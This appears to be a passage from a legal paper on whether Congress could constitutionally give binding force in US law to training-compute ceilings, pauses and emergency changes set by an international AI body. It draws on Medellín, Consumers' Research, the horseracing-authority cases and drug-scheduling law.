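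Congress later took a safer approach to methyl bromide by requiring EPA to follow the phase-out schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998", and no stricter one. Congress knew what schedule it was adopting, and a later international meeting could not tighten it for American companies. The Clean Air Act therefore contains both an open-ended reference to future international decisions and a reference fixed to a date.

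### Should Congress have to say so plainly?

Some scholars want courts to presume that an international body's decisions have no domestic force unless US law clearly says otherwise. McGinnis traces this approach, called a clear-statement rule, to two law professors. Curtis Bradley proposed in 2003 that courts presume such decisions are not enforceable until Congress implements them. Julian Ku argued in 2006 that courts should require a "super-strong clear statement" before finding that a delegation is binding domestically.

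McGinnis thinks the Supreme Court in effect adopted a clear-statement rule in *Medellín*. He agrees with Breyer that the majority asked for more clarity than the Court usually demands of treaties, but he thinks delegation justifies this. Senators can read a rule written into a treaty before they vote, but they cannot know what an international body will later decide under it. A clear-statement rule makes supporters announce that those decisions will bind Americans, which gives opponents a chance to object before the power is delegated. This makes delegation politically harder without requiring judges to decide which international bodies deserve power.

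McGinnis thinks the same concern explains why Bush lost. In 2003 the Court had let a presidential agreement with Germany on Nazi-era insurance claims override a California law. In that case the President was pursuing his own policy, and voters could blame him for it. In *Medellín*, Bush was carrying out a judgment his administration disagreed with, and a week after his memorandum the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Optional Protocol. Voters could not easily tell whether he or the ICJ was responsible.

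This account of the case is persuasive, but the majority did not describe its decision that way. Roberts rejected as a caricature the idea that a treaty must use special words to have domestic effect. He asked for a clear statement when writing about state procedural rules, which an AI agreement might never affect. A lower court could follow McGinnis and apply a strict rule to every international delegation, or it could apply the ordinary test for self-execution to each agreement.

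Critics of the rule fear that it will make agreements less dependable. Breyer complained of "legalistic hurdles" that could threaten existing commercial treaties and make new ones harder to negotiate. Cotter argues that the methyl bromide ruling will cripple Congress's ability to join treaties that adapt to changing conditions. He also notes that the Clean Air Act forbids interpreting it to abrogate American obligations under the Protocol. Congress had written two instructions to respect the Protocol, but the court found them insufficient.

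Duncan Hollis, a lawyer for the American delegation when the parties agreed on the exemptions, makes a more specific criticism in the Opinio Juris post. He had never heard anyone suggest that the decisions would have no legal force. In his view, Randolph missed a middle possibility, that a decision can bind the United States under international law without being enforceable in its courts. World Trade Organization rulings work this way. By calling the decisions political, the court seemed to let EPA ignore the limits on exemptions without legal consequences. Hollis worried that other judges would say the same of aviation standards or the moratorium on commercial whaling.

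Knox suggests that the court may have avoided the middle position because any exemption that broke the parties' decisions would then have violated the Clean Air Act. EPA could grant exemptions only if they were consistent with the Protocol, and they would not be if they broke decisions that were binding under it. To rule for EPA without reaching the constitutional question, the court had to deny that the decisions were binding at all.

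A clear-statement rule is easier to defend than the court's description of the decisions. Congress can satisfy the rule with one sentence, as it did for adjustments and investment awards, and a judge can apply it and still accept that the United States has an international duty. The rule's drawback is that if an agreement can pass the Senate only when its domestic effect is left vague, foreign governments will gain less than they thought.

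### What this means for an AI agreement

Suppose again that the Director-General lowers the MIRI agreement's training ceiling while an American company is halfway through an approved run that exceeds the new limit. Whether the company must stop depends on what Congress has written.

If Congress has passed no statute, the company is almost certainly free to continue. In the draft, governments promise to prohibit and prevent certain training, which is closer to "undertakes to comply" than to a command to a court. For restricted research, the draft also requires each country to pass whatever laws are needed, and Stevens gave a similar promise to adopt legislation as an example of language that rules out direct effect. After *Medellín*, the President could not order the company to stop based on such a treaty alone. He would need authority from a statute or the Constitution.

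Suppose Congress has told an agency to license training runs "to the extent consistent with" the agreement. That wording failed in the methyl bromide case, and a court might again decline to treat the new ceiling as law. The lower ceiling would change a number in the agreement, so it looks more like an adjustment than like the exemption decisions. But unlike the Clean Air Act, the imaginary statute does not mention later changes. The company could probably continue until the agency changed its licence or issued a rule. An American official would then have made the decision and could be held responsible for it.

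That protection takes time, however. EPA's rule on methyl bromide came about nine months after the parties' decision, while the Director-General's emergency changes may last only thirty days. An agency working at EPA's pace would still be drafting its rule when the emergency change expired. Stevens suggested that Congress could make international judgments enforceable after a waiting period, to give American officials time to intervene, and cited a 120-day wait for fishery agreements. A wait that long would also outlast the emergency change. The case for making an AI body's decisions binding automatically therefore grows stronger the faster the body needs to act.

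A vague agreement could still influence US law in a smaller way. Randolph accepted that the parties' decisions might help a court interpret an ambiguous term, and Edwards discussed a case in which judges had used a later agreement among airlines to interpret a treaty on air travel. If a statute used the agreement's wording to ban research that made AI "significantly more capable", a judge might consult the technical body's view of what "significantly" means, but would not have to accept it.

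Congress could remove the doubt by defining the legal ceiling as whatever figure the technical body has most recently adopted. The company would then have to stop its run on the day the figure changed or face penalties under US law. Foreign governments would probably prefer this version, since it does not depend on an American agency's cooperation. But a judge could no longer call the new ceiling a political commitment between governments, and would have to decide whether Congress may give an international body the power to set it.

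## May Congress give rulemaking power to an international body?

If a statute automatically adopts the international body's latest ceiling, a company that wants to keep training would have to argue that Congress has given away its legislative power. The company would almost certainly lose if the statute instead let a federal agency set the ceiling and gave it reasonable guidance. Its chances are better when a council of governments sets the ceiling, because the Supreme Court's explanation of why agencies may make rules depends on their being part of the US government.

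### What counts as enough guidance

The intelligible-principle test comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had let the President adjust import duties to equalise the costs of producing goods at home and abroad, and an importer objected that only Congress could set a tax. The Court upheld the statute. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that Congress does not give away legislative power if it lays down an intelligible principle that the recipient must follow. Applying the principle in that case was close to arithmetic, since the President had to compare two sets of costs.

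Two delegations failed the test in 1935. One let the President ban shipments of certain oil without any criterion for when to do so (*Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*). The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for trades across the country, guided only by general aims such as expanding the economy (*A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*). The Court has since accepted instructions to regulate in the "public interest", to set "just and reasonable" rates, and to set air-quality standards at levels "requisite to protect the public health".

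*Gundy v. United States* (2019) nearly ended this leniency. Congress had required sex offenders to register and left the Attorney General to specify how the duty applied to people convicted before the law passed. Four justices upheld the delegation, reading the statute to require registration of those people as soon as feasible. Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote but said he would support reconsidering the test if a majority wanted to. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas; Justice Brett Kavanaugh took no part. Gorsuch thought Congress must make the policy decisions itself when it regulates private conduct, but could let others fill in details, find the facts on which a rule's application depends, or exercise discretion over matters that already belong to the executive or the courts.

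Gorsuch did not win a majority in the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications carriers must pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the payment every quarter as a share of each carrier's revenue, and for early 2022 it chose 25.2%. The statute sets no rate or cap, but requires the FCC to collect what is "sufficient". Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that this gave the agency an unlimited power to tax.

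Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices, disagreed. Congress must make clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the limits of its authority, with enough guidance for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has obeyed. An agency whose decisions affect the whole national economy needs more guidance than one settling a narrow technical point. Kagan read "sufficient" as setting a maximum as well as a minimum. If you ask a friend to order sufficient food for five people and 500 boxes of pizza arrive, the friend has not followed instructions. Congress had also said the money was for services that are essential, affordable and already used by most residential customers.

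Two of her arguments would help Congress write an AI statute. She refused to require a numerical limit, because a law that let the FCC raise up to $5 trillion would have one and still barely constrain the agency. She also accepted Congress's description of universal service as an "evolving level" of service, since a programme tied to landlines would have become obsolete. On this reasoning, Congress may leave a FLOP figure out of the law and let a threshold change with the technology.

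Gorsuch dissented again, with Thomas and Alito. He applied the existing test but thought that Congress must set the rate, or at least a cap, when it delegates a power as great as taxation. He noted that the carriers' rate had risen from under 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% without any change to the statute. SCOTUSblog reports that he urged his colleagues to look for guides beyond the intelligible-principle test, though he did not develop them. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority but doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against delegating to private actors. The Court had assumed that such a rule exists when it approved the FCC's use of a private company to help with the calculations.

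Roberts, who had joined Gorsuch's dissent in 2019, was in Kagan's majority. According to a commentary on the administrative-law blog Notice & Comment, the Court's interest in a stricter doctrine is fading. The commentary suggests this is more likely because the Court has already addressed its concerns in other ways than because nobody has found a workable replacement for the test. The Court no longer defers to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and under the major questions doctrine it will not find that Congress granted an extraordinary power unless Congress did so clearly.

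### Would an instruction about superintelligence pass?

Congress might tell the body only to "set thresholds that prevent superintelligence". That instruction states a policy, which is more than Congress did for oil shipments in 1935, and it covers one activity instead of every trade in the country. It is comparable to the air-quality law, which also requires a regulator to find the level that avoids a harm. A sympathetic judge would read "prevent" as Kagan read "sufficient", so the body could not set a threshold lower than prevention requires.

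But nobody knows how low a ceiling must be to prevent superintelligence. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP might be enough, and 10^20 would be more likely to work. If the body must be certain, it can call almost any reduction necessary. Regulators of air pollution can draw on studies of people who have breathed it, but nobody has observed a superintelligence, so a judge asked whether a ceiling of 10^22 was too low would have little to compare it with. The term "superintelligence" is also vague, since the MIRI definition requires AI to be "substantially" smarter than humans without specifying by how much.

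If Congress gave the instruction to a federal agency, the Court would probably uphold it, because the Court has upheld vaguer ones and reads them in the context of the whole statute. It would still be a poor choice, because the three dissenters in *Consumers' Research* would probably reject it, and even under Kagan's test Congress must give more guidance as the economic stakes rise.

Congress could reduce the risk by fixing the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP and requiring the body to lower it in proportion to measured gains in algorithmic efficiency, but never below 10^22. If the computation needed for a given capability fell to a third in one year, the ceiling would drop to about 3.3 × 10^23. The body would measure efficiency and calculate the ceiling from it, much as the President compared production costs in *J.W. Hampton*. The measurements would be open to dispute, but a court could tell whether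 the body had used them. This version might satisfy even Gorsuch's stricter approach, which permits rules that depend on fact-finding, although he was describing facts found by the executive.

The other rulemaking powers in the MIRI draft are bounded to different degrees. The draft's description of restricted research partly bounds the technical body's power to redefine it. The body's power to pause whole classes of training over "worrisome" behaviour is less bounded, and the Council's power to amend the agreement has no such boundary. Even *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation*, which generally defends such grants, concedes that a court might find no intelligible principle in an unconstrained power to amend a treaty. Its examples are treaties that members can amend without unanimous consent, whereas the United States could block an amendment to the MIRI agreement. That veto protects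 the country from unwanted changes, but it gives the Council no guidance on which changes Congress would accept.

### Is a limit on training a matter of foreign affairs?

Supporters of an AI agreement could argue that Congress need not give as much guidance because the subject is foreign policy. Their best precedent is *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), decided a year after the two invalidations. Congress had let President Franklin Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. The Court upheld the statute, explaining that Congress must often give the President more freedom in foreign affairs than it could in domestic affairs.

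Kavanaugh relied on that case in his concurrence in *Consumers’ Research*. He wrote that the nondelegation doctrine plays an even smaller part in national security and foreign policy because the President has constitutional powers of his own there. Gorsuch had allowed for the same idea in *Gundy*, reasoning that a statute that leaves the President wide discretion might not transfer any legislative power where the Constitution already gives him authority.

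The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) shows how far the justices disagree about extending this latitude. A 1977 emergency-powers statute lets the President "regulate" importation to deal with foreign threats. President Trump used it to impose tariffs on nearly every trading partner, and the rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. Six justices held that the statute does not authorise tariffs. Because they were interpreting the statute, they did not decide how much tariff power Congress could have given away.

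The government had asked the Court not to apply the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs, and Kavanaugh agreed in a dissent that Thomas and Alito joined. Roberts refused, in a part of his opinion that only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined. He reasoned that the President has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime, so their effect on foreign relations does not make it more likely that Congress gave up its power in vague words. He left open what the rule should be for other powers that affect foreign affairs. Kagan and two colleagues thought ordinary interpretation was enough without the doctrine. Thomas also wrote a separate dissent, which Gorsuch describes as holding that Congress may give the President most of its powers, including the tariff power, without limit.

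The Court therefore has no majority for or against a foreign-affairs exception to the major questions doctrine. Roberts's reasoning is still a problem for an AI agreement, because if imposing tariffs is a domestic power with foreign consequences, limiting training looks like one too. A training limit is even more domestic than a tariff, since it would apply to an American company running its own chips in Texas rather than to goods crossing the border. The President also has no general power to license what companies do with their computers.

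A supporter would answer that American companies would accept the limit in exchange for Chinese companies doing the same, and that a dangerous model would not stay in the country that trained it. These are real differences from ordinary business regulation. But the government made a similar argument about tariffs, telling the Court that international agreements reached in reliance on them could be worth $15 trillion, and Roberts was not persuaded. A treaty also does not turn every subject it covers into foreign affairs. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), which Gorsuch discusses in his tariff opinion, the Court would not apply the statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention to a local poisoning without a clear sign that Congress meant it to.

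Even if a court treated the training limit as a matter of foreign affairs, *Curtiss-Wright* gave the extra freedom to the President. Kavanaugh attributed that freedom to the President's own constitutional authority, which an international council does not share. The foreign-affairs argument is stronger if a new threshold needs the consent of the President's representative, because one could then say that Congress gave the discretion to the President and merely required him to get other countries' agreement before using it.

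The Director-General's emergency changes under the MIRI draft don't fit that description, because they can take effect before any American official has agreed. The justices who joined Roberts would also be wary of claims of emergency. Roberts repeated Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and noted that the first emergency declared under the 1977 statute, over the Iranian hostage crisis, is still in force.

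### Does it matter who receives the power?

The simplest argument in *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* is that if the constitutional fault is that somebody other than Congress makes law, it should not matter whether that somebody works in Washington or Geneva. Taft's wording gives this argument some support, because he wrote of the "person or body" that Congress authorises and did not limit the test to federal agencies.

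Most of the Note is about the consequences of delegation. Besides the lack of accountability that McGinnis describes, critics fear that international officials will depart from what Congress intended or keep policies that American voters have abandoned. The Note replies that Congress can foresee this and refuse to delegate, or delegate less. An organisation that wants to keep the United States as a member must consider its wishes, and under some agreements the United States holds a veto. Delegating to an international body also lets countries make promises that others will believe, which delegating to a domestic agency cannot do. For example, the Montreal Protocol's members might not have reached an agreement on methyl bromide without leaving the exemptions for later.

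The Note then argues that even if the critics are right about the drawbacks, judges are badly placed to weigh them. Courts have never found a reliable way to decide how much discretion is too much, and they know less about foreign relations than the President and Congress do. A stricter rule might also weaken American negotiators and prevent agreements that nobody had good reason to fear.

These are reasons for judges to be cautious, but they don't answer the best reply, which is about the purpose of the intelligible-principle test. In *Consumers' Research*, Kagan described Congress as seeking help from "coordinate branches" and leaving discretion to "executive agencies". Kavanaugh gave the theory behind this, which is that an agency making rules under an intelligible principle is carrying out a law, and so exercising the executive power that the Constitution gives the President, rather than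 legislating by permission. Guidance from Congress matters because it keeps the agency's work executive rather than legislative.

An international body has no share of the President's executive power, so on Kavanaugh's theory it is hard to see how its rules could count as executing American law, even if Congress gave it very precise guidance. Supporters can avoid this problem if the body only reports a fact, such as the year's gain in algorithmic efficiency, because Congress would already have decided what follows from that fact. The problem is harder to avoid if the body chooses how much risk Americans should accept.

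*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* anticipated this objection and answered that courts did not apply it at home, where they allowed independent agencies. If judges tolerated American regulators whom the President could not control, the paper argued, they had little reason to be stricter about foreign ones. That was a good answer in 2012, but *Slaughter* has made it much weaker.

In his concurrence, Kavanaugh asked whom the people should blame for a bad policy adopted by an agency that no elected official controls, and he proposed two remedies. The Court could let the President dismiss the agency's leaders, or it could apply a stricter nondelegation doctrine, for example by requiring the agency to submit its rules to Congress for approval. The Court chose dismissal in *Slaughter*. The President could hardly dismiss the members of an international council, so a judge who shares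 Kavanaugh's concern would be left with the stricter doctrine. Congress might then have to vote on each new training threshold, causing the delay that the MIRI draft is meant to avoid.

American courts would keep some control over the body. If the FCC overcharges carriers, a court can set its decision aside. A federal judge could not cancel the international body's threshold for the rest of the world, but could refuse to convict an American company of exceeding it because the body had gone beyond what Congress authorised. Congress could also repeal the statute, but a President committed to the AI agreement could veto the repeal. Gorsuch points out in *Learning Resources* that a President can veto an attempt to take back a power Congress has given him.

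At least one President, George W. Bush, has doubted such arrangements. The Clean Diamond Trade Act of 2003, which targets trade in diamonds that finance wars, was to take effect once the President certified that the World Trade Organization had granted a waiver or that the UN Security Council had adopted a suitable resolution. Bush signed it but objected that a mandatory duty to certify might unconstitutionally delegate legislative power to international bodies, and he said he would treat the duty as discretionary. His view does not bind the courts, and the power he objected to was much smaller than control over AI training, because the two organisations could have affected only when the law took effect, not what it prohibited.

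### How UN decisions become American drug law

The closest working example of an international body setting rules for Americans is a provision on narcotics that Congress enacted in 1970. The United States had joined the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs in 1967. Under that treaty, a member country or the World Health Organization (WHO) can propose international controls on a drug. The WHO reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of government representatives, then decides by simple majority, but it can add a drug to the treaty's lists only if the WHO has recommended it. The decision binds each country once the UN Secretary-General notifies that country. The United States has no veto, but like any member country it has 90 days to ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision, and the Council's ruling is final.

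Section 811(d)(1) of the Controlled Substances Act links this procedure to American criminal law. If a treaty in force on October 27, 1970 requires the United States to control a drug, the Attorney General "shall issue an order" placing it on whichever of the Act's schedules he thinks most appropriate for meeting the obligation. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which acts for him, may skip the findings, medical evaluation and public rulemaking that the Act normally requires. For instance, after the UN added a synthetic opioid called AH-7921 to the Single Convention's lists in 2015, DEA put it on Schedule I, the most restrictive category. Its unauthorised possession or sale then carried federal criminal penalties.

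Critics argued in 2023 that the provision is invalid because it lets UN bodies write American criminal law. Voters cannot remove the Commission's members, and DEA cannot reject its decisions. The critics also argue that the arrangement weakened the states as well as Congress, because federal officials originally wanted a drug treaty partly to gain power over marijuana use that they believed only the states could regulate.

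A defender can point to real limits. The treaty covers only narcotic drugs. The WHO must find that a new substance is open to abuse and causes harm similar to that of the drugs already listed, or that it can be converted into one of them. Congress could read those criteria before it passed the Act. An American official also issues the order and chooses the schedule.

No court appears to have ruled on whether section 811(d)(1) violates the nondelegation doctrine. The D.C. Circuit interpreted the provision in *NORML v. DEA* (1977), a dispute over marijuana, and held that the treaty sets only a minimum level of control. If more than one schedule would satisfy the treaty, DEA must use the Act's ordinary medical and scientific review to choose between them. The ruling left American officials more discretion than DEA had argued the treaty allowed.

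In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a neighbouring provision, which lets the Attorney General schedule a drug temporarily if he finds it necessary to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The Court did not decide whether Congress must give more guidance when breaking a rule is a crime, because it thought the statute gave enough either way. *Touby* would help defend the wording of an AI statute with criminal penalties. The case did not involve delegation to a foreign body, since the Attorney General made the finding himself.

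Congress could copy the drug provision for AI. The statute would require the Secretary of Commerce to adopt by order, without the usual rulemaking, any training threshold that the agreement obliges the United States to apply. The order could take effect within days, and an American official would have signed it. But the Attorney General has some choice among drug schedules, while a single FLOP figure would leave the Secretary nothing to decide. A court would almost certainly ask whether the international body had made the rule. The drug provision has survived for half a century without a decisive challenge, perhaps partly because few lawful businesses depend on a new synthetic opioid. A serious challenge to the AI provision seems more likely, because a lower training ceiling would affect some of the richest companies in the world.

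## Do the limits on giving power to private or foreign outsiders apply?

If the Secretary of Commerce must sign whatever training threshold an international body adopts, an American company could object that outsiders made the decision, even if Congress gave enough guidance. When the outsiders are private, courts apply the private nondelegation doctrine, which requires a federal agency to control what the outsider does, even if Congress gave careful instructions. An international body is not a private business, but no American agency controls it.

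### Coal prices and telephone subsidies

The doctrine comes mainly from two disputes over coal. In the first, Congress had let the producers of two thirds of the country's coal and representatives of most of the miners agree on maximum working hours that also bound other producers. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). It called the arrangement "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because Congress had given the power to businesses that might gain by harming the competitors they regulated, rather than to "an official or an official body, presumptively disinterested".

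Congress rewrote the law the next year. Local boards of coal producers could still propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards now worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance" and the commission set the prices.

*Consumers' Research* applied the same reasoning to the private company that projects the quarterly cost of the FCC's telephone subsidies. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and will reconsider any of its decisions from scratch. The Court described the company as "just doing arithmetic" and stressed that its projections could not take effect without the FCC's approval. The FCC did not have to show that it often rejected the projections, because an agency may routinely accept an outsider's recommendations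 as long as it has the power to reject them.

An international body would easily pass this test if it only measured the year's gain in algorithmic efficiency and an American agency could check and correct the figure before using it. It would fail if it set a new ceiling that bound American companies immediately, no matter how precise Congress's instructions were.

### The horseracing cases

Most of the current law on private regulators comes from cases about thoroughbred racing. Thirty-eight state regimes regulated the sport until 2020, when Congress replaced much of that state regulation with national rules on doping and track safety. Congress gave the job of writing and enforcing those rules to the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a nonprofit corporation incorporated in Delaware shortly before the law passed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees the Authority.

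The original law required the FTC to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC answered that it had no power to second-guess the Authority. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that this put the private body above the agency. Congress responded by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, and the appeals courts that have reviewed the amended law agree that this fixed the problem with rulemaking.

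The 2022 ruling weighs against an AI statute modeled on the drug-scheduling law. A Secretary of Commerce who "shall" adopt the international body's threshold would be in much the same position as the FTC before the amendment, required to sign and unable to question the policy. If the rule against delegating power to private bodies applied to the international body, the Secretary's signature would not make the arrangement constitutional.

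The courts still disagree about enforcement. The Authority may investigate, issue subpoenas, search premises and impose fines, and it may sue in federal court for an order to stop a violation. The Sixth Circuit upheld these powers in December 2025 in *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025). Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton relied heavily on the fact that the challengers had attacked the enforcement provisions on their face, so they could win only by showing that the provisions had no valid application.

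Sutton easily found valid applications. Anyone the Authority punishes can ask an administrative law judge to decide the case afresh, and can then ask the FTC to do the same. Either may suspend the penalty in the meantime. If video shows a jockey whipping a horse too often, the Authority needs no search or subpoena, and the FTC can watch the same video and reach its own conclusion. Sutton added that the FTC could use its rulemaking power to make the Authority ask permission before acting. Two days after his decision, the FTC approved a rule that requires the Authority to get the FTC's consent before issuing a subpoena or filing a lawsuit.

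In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, decided in June 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement powers. The court thought review at the end of a case came too late. By then the Authority could have searched an owner's stables, taken his records, charged him and fined him, and each of those steps enforces federal law. The fine also takes effect as soon as the Authority imposes it, unless the judge or the FTC chooses to suspend it. An owner who settles for a smaller fine may never get a decision from the FTC. The court drew an analogy to traffic enforcement: if a city let car enthusiasts pull drivers over and ticket them, the enthusiasts would be enforcing the speed limit even if the police reviewed the tickets later.

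The Fifth Circuit also rejected Sutton's point about rulemaking. Congress had divided the work between the FTC and the Authority, and in the court's view the FTC could not change that division by issuing a rule. Lawsuits were the clearest example, because the statute let the Authority sue for injunctions and gave the FTC no role in those suits.

Some of this disagreement is about procedure. Sutton left room for a later challenge by someone the Authority had actually harmed, and he cited a 2024 case that shows when such a challenge might succeed. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American brokerages, tried to expel a firm called Alpine Securities. The D.C. Circuit held that FINRA could not do so until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had reviewed the case, because a later win would not help a firm that had already shut down. Even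 the more lenient approach therefore requires an agency to review an outsider's order before it takes effect if the order would cause irreversible harm.

A company can usually restart a paused AI training run from a saved copy of the model, so an order to pause for a few days is closer to a fine than to expulsion, although idle chips are expensive and a rival may use the time to get ahead. An order to surrender the chips would be much closer to expulsion. A remote shutdown of the chips, which is also possible under the MIRI draft, might take effect before an American agency could review it. A court that accepted Sutton's reasoning could allow the pause and forbid the remote shutdown. The Fifth Circuit would probably forbid both unless an American official had approved them in advance.

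### What the Supreme Court has before it

In May 2026 Oklahoma asked the Supreme Court to review its loss in the Sixth Circuit. The Trump administration replied in August that the enforcement question deserved the Court's attention, but that the Fifth Circuit's ruling was the better case for deciding it. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, defend the Authority's powers by playing them down. In the example of the filmed jockey, they argue, the Authority's finding is in practice a recommendation that the FTC may accept or reject, so the Authority exercises no governmental power.

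Supporters of an international AI body could make the same argument by describing its findings as recommendations. But the argument works only if an American agency can reject a finding before it has consequences. The Fifth Circuit objected that fines take effect before the review, so whoever is fined goes without the money during the review even if the fine is called a recommendation.

In a separate petition, No. 26-332, the Texas racetrack company Gulf Coast Racing argues that the Authority is part of the government, so Congress had to follow the Appointments Clause in choosing its directors. The Fifth Circuit had rejected this argument because the government neither created the Authority nor appoints its board. Supreme Court Report, a website that tracks the Court's docket, listed both this petition and the administration's as pending in mid-September 2026. It estimated a 62% chance that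 the Court would take the administration's case and a 28% chance that it would take Gulf Coast's. The Court takes about 4% of such petitions.

If the Court hears the administration's case, it could side with the Sixth Circuit simply because the challengers attacked the whole statute at once, which would settle little for AI. A ruling on whether review after the fact is enough would matter much more, because inspections and emergency pauses are useful mainly when they happen quickly.

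### A FINRA for AI developers

The same dispute has arisen in domestic AI policy over proposals for a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA. Developers would belong to a private organisation that wrote and enforced safety rules under a federal agency's supervision. The Washington Legal Foundation, which favours free enterprise, objected to the idea on constitutional grounds in August 2026.

Critics of such a body can now cite the Fifth Circuit on enforcement and the *Alpine* decision on expulsion. Defenders can cite more cases. Federal appeals courts have repeatedly approved the securities model since the 1950s because the SEC can change the private bodies' rules and reviews their disciplinary decisions afresh.

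The Fifth Circuit treated FINRA's design as better than the horseracing body's. The SEC can investigate and punish violations without waiting for FINRA, take away FINRA's power to enforce its rules, and remove its directors for cause. Only the SEC can bring civil suits to enforce the securities laws. The FTC has none of these powers over the horseracing body. A private AI regulator could therefore survive even in the Fifth Circuit if Congress gave the supervising agency the SEC's powers and enough staff to use them. The government would still have to pay for a capable federal agency, though avoiding that expense is presumably part of the appeal for some supporters of a private regulator.

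Thousands of firms belong to FINRA, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. If those companies ran the regulator, each would vote on its closest rivals' products, which is very near to what the Court condemned in *Carter Coal*. The horseracing law deals with this problem by reserving five of the Authority's nine board seats for people from outside the industry and barring anyone with a financial interest in the horses from all nine. The Fifth Circuit accepted that such provisions defeated a general claim of bias. An AI regulator could copy them, though it might struggle to find enough people who understand frontier training and have no stake in a developer.

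The securities model offers little support for giving power to an international body. The SEC's approval matters because the SEC can overrule FINRA and ultimately replace it. The United States could veto many decisions under the MIRI draft, but it could not rewrite them, and it could not replace the Director-General without China's agreement.

### When foreign governments define an American crime

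American law already gives some effect to decisions by foreign governments. The Lacey Act makes it a federal crime to import or trade wildlife taken in violation of foreign law. Congress does not review each foreign rule first, so if Honduras changes its fishing regulations, the change can affect what an American importer may lawfully buy.

In *United States v. McNab* (2003), the Eleventh Circuit upheld the convictions of people who had imported Honduran lobster tails. Three of the defendants had received prison sentences of about eight years on Lacey Act and related charges. Some of the lobsters were smaller than Honduran regulations allowed, and the exporters had packed the tails in plastic bags instead of the required cardboard boxes. Honduran officials later told the court that the regulations had been invalid, but the court relied on what Honduras had said at the time of the trial.

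Paul Larkin, a lawyer at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, argues that Congress may not do this. Foreign officials hold no office under the Constitution, and American voters can't remove them. He sees no reason why Congress may let a foreign ministry write binding rules for Americans if it may not let coal companies do so. He objects specifically to the use of future foreign law. If Congress had copied the Honduran regulations into a statute as they stood on a given date, its members would at least have known what they were making a crime.

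The Third Circuit in 1979 and the Eleventh Circuit in 1988 rejected the delegation argument, holding that the Lacey Act gives foreign governments no legislative power. Congress decided to keep illegally taken wildlife out of American commerce, and foreign law only identifies which wildlife that is. The Supreme Court had already upheld a similar domestic statute in *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958). That statute applies each state's current criminal law, including laws the state passes later, on federal land inside that state.

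The courts' answer is reasonable for lobster imports. Honduras writes its fishing rules to govern its own waters, whether or not the United States uses them, and an importer who dislikes the rules can buy lobster elsewhere. Congress also has its own policy of not rewarding poachers. *Sharpnack* helps supporters of incorporating foreign law less than it first appears to, because the laws it covers are written by state legislators whom Americans elect.

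A training ceiling set by an international body would instead govern what a company does with its own computers in Texas, and the body would have written it for that purpose. Congress would not be discouraging foreign conduct or respecting a separate foreign law. A closer AI equivalent of the Lacey Act would forbid Americans to sell a model trained abroad in breach of the host country's law. The existing cases would support that statute fairly well, but it would not stop any training runs in the United States.

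The Supreme Court also considered the recipient's own authority in *United States v. Mazurie* (1975), a case about a Native American tribe. Congress had let the tribe decide who could sell alcohol on its reservation, and the tribe had turned down bar owners who were not members and owned their land. The Court upheld the arrangement, reasoning that the limits on delegation are less strict when the recipient already has independent authority over the subject, and it distinguished tribes from private clubs. Honduras has that kind of authority over Honduran lobsters, but an international AI body would have no authority over computers in Texas except what the United States gave it.

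### Is an international body more like a coal company or an agency?

No court appears to have applied the private nondelegation doctrine to a treaty body. A supporter of such a body would start with *Carter Coal*, which condemned a grant of power to private businesses and contrasted them with official bodies. The members of an international council represent governments and don't own businesses that compete with the ones they regulate. The Senate or both houses of Congress would also have approved the agreement that created their jobs.

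But the reasons courts now give for the doctrine apply to more than private business. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that because the Constitution stops the three branches from exchanging powers among themselves, it must also stop them from handing unchecked power to a "non-federal entity". Sutton objected to regulators who are "not elected, nominated, removable, or impeachable" by Americans, a description that fits a Director-General at least as well as the head of a horseracing association. In a 2004 telecommunications case, the D.C. Circuit took a similar view of delegation by agencies, holding that they may not pass their decisions to outside bodies, "private or sovereign", without clear authority from Congress. That ruling was about statutes, and Congress could supply the authority, but the court saw no reason to trust an outside body more simply because it was a government rather than a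 company.

Gulf Coast's case supports the same conclusion. The company warned that if the Appointments Clause did not cover private bodies, Congress could avoid it by giving executive power to a corporation. The Fifth Circuit replied that the private nondelegation doctrine prevents this. In its view, a body is either part of the government, in which case its leaders may have to be appointed as officers, or outside the government, in which case an agency must supervise it. If international bodies were exempt from both requirements, Congress could give an international council powers that it could not give to a federal commission with improperly appointed members or an unsupervised private corporation. A judge would want a good reason for that exemption, and the most likely one is that treaties are special.

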